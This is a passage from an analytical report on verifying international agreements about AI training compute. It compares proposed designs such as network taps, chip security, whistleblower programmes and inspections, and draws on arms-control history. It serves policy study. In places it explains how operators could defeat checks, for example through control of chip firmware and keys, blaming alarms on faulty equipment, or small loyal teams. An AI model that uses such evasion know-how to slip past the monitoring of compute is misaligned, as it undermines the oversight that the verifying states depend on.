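A clean result is more informative. At the lower false-alarm rate, only 13 of the 19,893 clusters that passed would be cheating, or 0.07%, down from 0.5% before the test. A regulator can therefore use even a mediocre test to decide where to look next, as long as it doesn't treat an alarm as proof.

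False alarms also weaken deterrence. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, assumes an opponent who will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden. Cheating doesn't pay if:

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

An operator may escape punishment by blaming an alarm on faulty equipment. If only a third of the alarms on cheating clusters led to a finding of guilt, the chance of being caught would fall from 87% to 29%, and the penalty would have to be about three and a half times the gain from cheating to deter it. The draft therefore calls for both sides to test the system for common faults before relying on it, and to agree on a procedure for deciding whether an alarm was an error or a violation.

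*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists responses that a verifier could use in turn: asking for clarification, investigating a particular site, requiring more intrusive checks there, pausing the cluster, and imposing a partial penalty. The early steps place little burden on an innocent operator, which matters if seven in ten flags are false alarms.

### Checks that fail together

A second test can make a flag much more reliable, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the verifier re-examines the 286 clusters flagged at the 1% rate, using another test that also catches 87% of cheats and falsely flags 1% of honest clusters. If the two tests are independent, the second will flag about 76 cheating clusters and two honest ones, so a cluster flagged twice is 97% likely to be cheating.

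If both tests react to regular cycles in power use, they will tend to flag the same innocent clusters. Suppose the second test also flags half of the innocent clusters flagged by the first. About 100 innocent clusters would then be flagged by both tests, and the chance that a cluster flagged by both is guilty would be only 43%.

The same problem affects missed violations. Two tests that each miss 13% of cheats would both miss only 1.7% if they were independent, but still 13% if the same disguise defeats both.

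Many of the checks share weaknesses. Chip counters, signed location replies and memory snapshots all depend on the chip's firmware and secret key, so an operator who controlled those could falsify all three. Serial-number checks, snapshot inspections and compute accounting all start from a list of known chips, so they cannot find a chip that isn't on it. A verifier should therefore count two checks as independent only if an operator would have to control different things to defeat them.

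Dependence between checks can also help the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that defeating a technical check requires people, who may disclose it. A specialist interviewed for the paper said that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail. A whistleblower programme could therefore expose tampering with the chips as well as the training it was meant to hide.

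### Four combined designs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divides verification into four tasks. The verifier has to confirm that the declared work took place as described, that it complied with the rules, that the declared clusters did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared clusters. An operator will cheat where detection is least likely, so the weakest task limits the whole system. If three tasks each have a 95% chance of exposing a violation and the fourth has 40%, the chance of catching a careful operator is about 40%. Checking the declared run more precisely would not raise that chance, because the violation is elsewhere.

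The paper proposes six "layers", each meant to cover all four tasks:

- security features in the AI chips;
- network taps;
- sensors such as power meters, combined with re-running samples of the declared work;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

The paper calls the six layers "largely independent", which seems optimistic. The network taps and the sensors would probably both need a trusted cluster to analyse what they record, so a problem with that cluster could disable two layers. A small, loyal team would weaken the three layers that rely on people, though intelligence agencies can also intercept communications. Against a determined state, the six layers might provide only about three independent chances of detection.

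*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* relies more on access. It proposes tracking chips from the factory, letting inspectors count them and install cameras, and then requiring compute accounting. Inspections could start immediately, and the paper argues that they can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. It predicts that most of the other mechanisms will need years of research.

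In a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues describe two ways to check what a data centre computed. One uses the trusted execution environments in some AI chips, known as "confidential computing". The other adds new hardware to the network to fingerprint all the traffic. With either method, the operator later takes the original data to a neutral data centre that both states have inspected, where software tests it against the rules. Using both methods would give the verifier two sources of evidence that rely on different hardware, although both would still need the neutral data centre.

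The low-trust draft resembles the second of these and uses fingerprints and random checks much as Cankaya and colleagues' device would. It assumes that neither state will trust a chip made by the other, so each side relies only on processors it made itself, and several machines check one another's results.

| Design | What it relies on most | What is ready | Stated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) | Several layers of checks | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence | Short notice for these; substantial research for the rest |
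| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) | Access to sites and tracking of chips | Physical inspections | Years for most mechanisms; under two for one version of FlexHEG |
| Harack and colleagues (2025) | A neutral data centre | Confidential computing on some chips | Perhaps months for off-chip devices; about five years for the whole system |
| Low-trust draft (2026) | Network taps and sealed records | Off-the-shelf parts, in principle | Aims for deployment in weeks or months |

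These times refer to different things. The low-trust draft requires that a finished system be installable in "weeks or months", but doesn't show that anyone could do this. Harack and colleagues give "several months" for designing, building and deploying off-chip devices, and rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

Ansari gives the longest estimate, six to eight years or more for the tools a treaty body would need. His estimate includes meters built into new chips, whereas the other designs save time by adding equipment to existing machines. Replacing chips would also be expensive, at $120 billion for 4 million H100s according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

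Ansari's schedule may also be too slow. He thinks the concentration of chip-making that lets governments require meters could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view, or 2036 on an optimistic one. By Aarne and colleagues' estimate, meters would not be widespread before mid-2032 even if work began in January 2027.

Some parts have reached the pilot stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by the engineering company Amodo, describes the company's own pilot, which combines network taps with re-running inference on one rack of H200s. Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers. In those tests, a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. The field lacks tests like these more than anything else, though a few racks are far fewer than the 100,000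 chips in the example. Research money has also been scarce. FlexHEG received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, about the price of 140 H100s.

### Is total FLOP too coarse?

The low-trust draft argues that a verifier shouldn't focus on total training FLOP at all. It predicts that a serious agreement would contain rules such as approving each model before use, banning certain uses, and keeping models' written reasoning readable to humans. A compute total can't show whether these rules are being followed, and the draft argues that the share of chip time spent on training can't either. It therefore calls for a record detailed enough to identify every forward pass through a model, including when and on which chip it ran.

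This argument depends on the rules, because if a law or treaty sets a compute threshold, the total is what the verifier needs to know. But the example suggests another reason to want the detailed record. To rule out the hidden run, a verifier has to account for nearly all the chips' time, and a verifier who could do that would already know a lot about which models were running.

A detailed record could also provide the total. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that training compute follows from a model's design and training data, so a system that can verify both can calculate the FLOP. But the record contains far more of the operator's secrets than a single number does.

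### Inspection against secrecy

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban would have needed inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. According to an article in War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, because every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The two sides never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one kind that required intrusive inspection.

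Later treaties partly solved the problem. Several, including START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar means of observation. Each side could then check a good deal without entering the other's territory. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), examined 33 arms-control treaties and found ten such clauses, all in agreements between two states.

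Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Watching the gate was enough, because a banned missile had to leave by truck.

AI training is harder to check from the gate. A missile silo has one purpose and is visible from above, whereas a fermenter looks the same whether it is making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. War on the Rocks places AI clusters between the two. The buildings are large and visible, but one cluster may serve a chatbot, a research group and an intelligence agency. To confirm that the 70,000 chips in the example were used only for inference, an inspector might need to see all of that work.

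Even harmless-looking data can reveal secrets. Regular reports of chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and reports of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is. The other side can also keep the data and analyse it years later with better AI.

A neutral data centre is one answer to this problem, because the rival state receives only the result of the tests. Similarly, sensors could report a conclusion instead of their readings. In the low-trust draft, the sensors that monitor for data leaving a site by radio or sound would send the verifier only an alarm.

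A War on the Rocks article uses "filterability" to mean that the inspected state can confirm what the other side collected, kept and disclosed. According to the article, no system has been proven to achieve this goal against a rival state.

Pass-or-fail verdicts also make false alarms harder to resolve, because a "fail" doesn't show what caused it. If seven alarms in ten are wrong, the verifier has to find the cause of each one, and the accused state would have to reveal more to clear its name. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual compute readings to trigger inspections automatically, because states are often reluctant to accuse a violator that has a powerful ally. With 1% false alarms, that rule would send inspectors to 199 honest clusters and 87 cheating ones, and a state worried about spying could fairly object.

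Arms-control treaties have worked without certain verification. US Secretary of State George Shultz told the Senate in 1988 that "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," but he judged the checks in the 1987 treaty good enough. An AI treaty would require a similar judgement, though the acceptable error might have to shrink over time as the same amount of computation produces more capable models.

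### What a regulator needs and what a rival state needs

A regulator could investigate the example with tools that already exist. It would start with the logs that assign chips to jobs and ask the operator to explain any group of inference chips that worked together for weeks. If a cloud provider owned the chips, the regulator could compare those logs with the provider's records. Ansari rates three tools as strong fits for domestic regulation: cloud records, customer identity checks and software that detects training. All three are usable now or nearly so. He expects companies to attack mostly through software, and signed firmware and similar protections can make such attacks harder.

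The regulator's other advantage is that a company's staff may report a hidden run. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Meta listed 529 to Llama 3. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so that someone working on an undeclared run would notice it was missing. If 50 people knew about the run and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 64%. A state could instead pick 20 trusted people, and if each had a 0.5% chance of reporting the run, the chance of at least one report would be about 10%. Automated research could further reduce the number of people involved.

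A rival state can't rely on most of these tools, because the operator, the cloud provider, the chip maker and the host government could all be working together. Ansari expects a state to be able to take apart and alter individual chips, though doing this to thousands would be impractical. He considers a flaw introduced during design or manufacturing more dangerous, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

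With current tools, a rival state could count the chips at declared sites if the host government let its inspectors in. It could also install its own power meters and look for other sites using satellites and intelligence. None of this would reliably reveal that 7,000 of the 70,000 inference chips were being used for training.

War on the Rocks considers a pact less strict than a ban, in which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a set size in advance but could then carry it out. Each side would have less reason to hide a run it could do openly, but a hidden run would still be a violation and just as hard to find. The pact would appeal only to states that expected a small lead in AI to be temporary, because a state that believed its lead could become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival.
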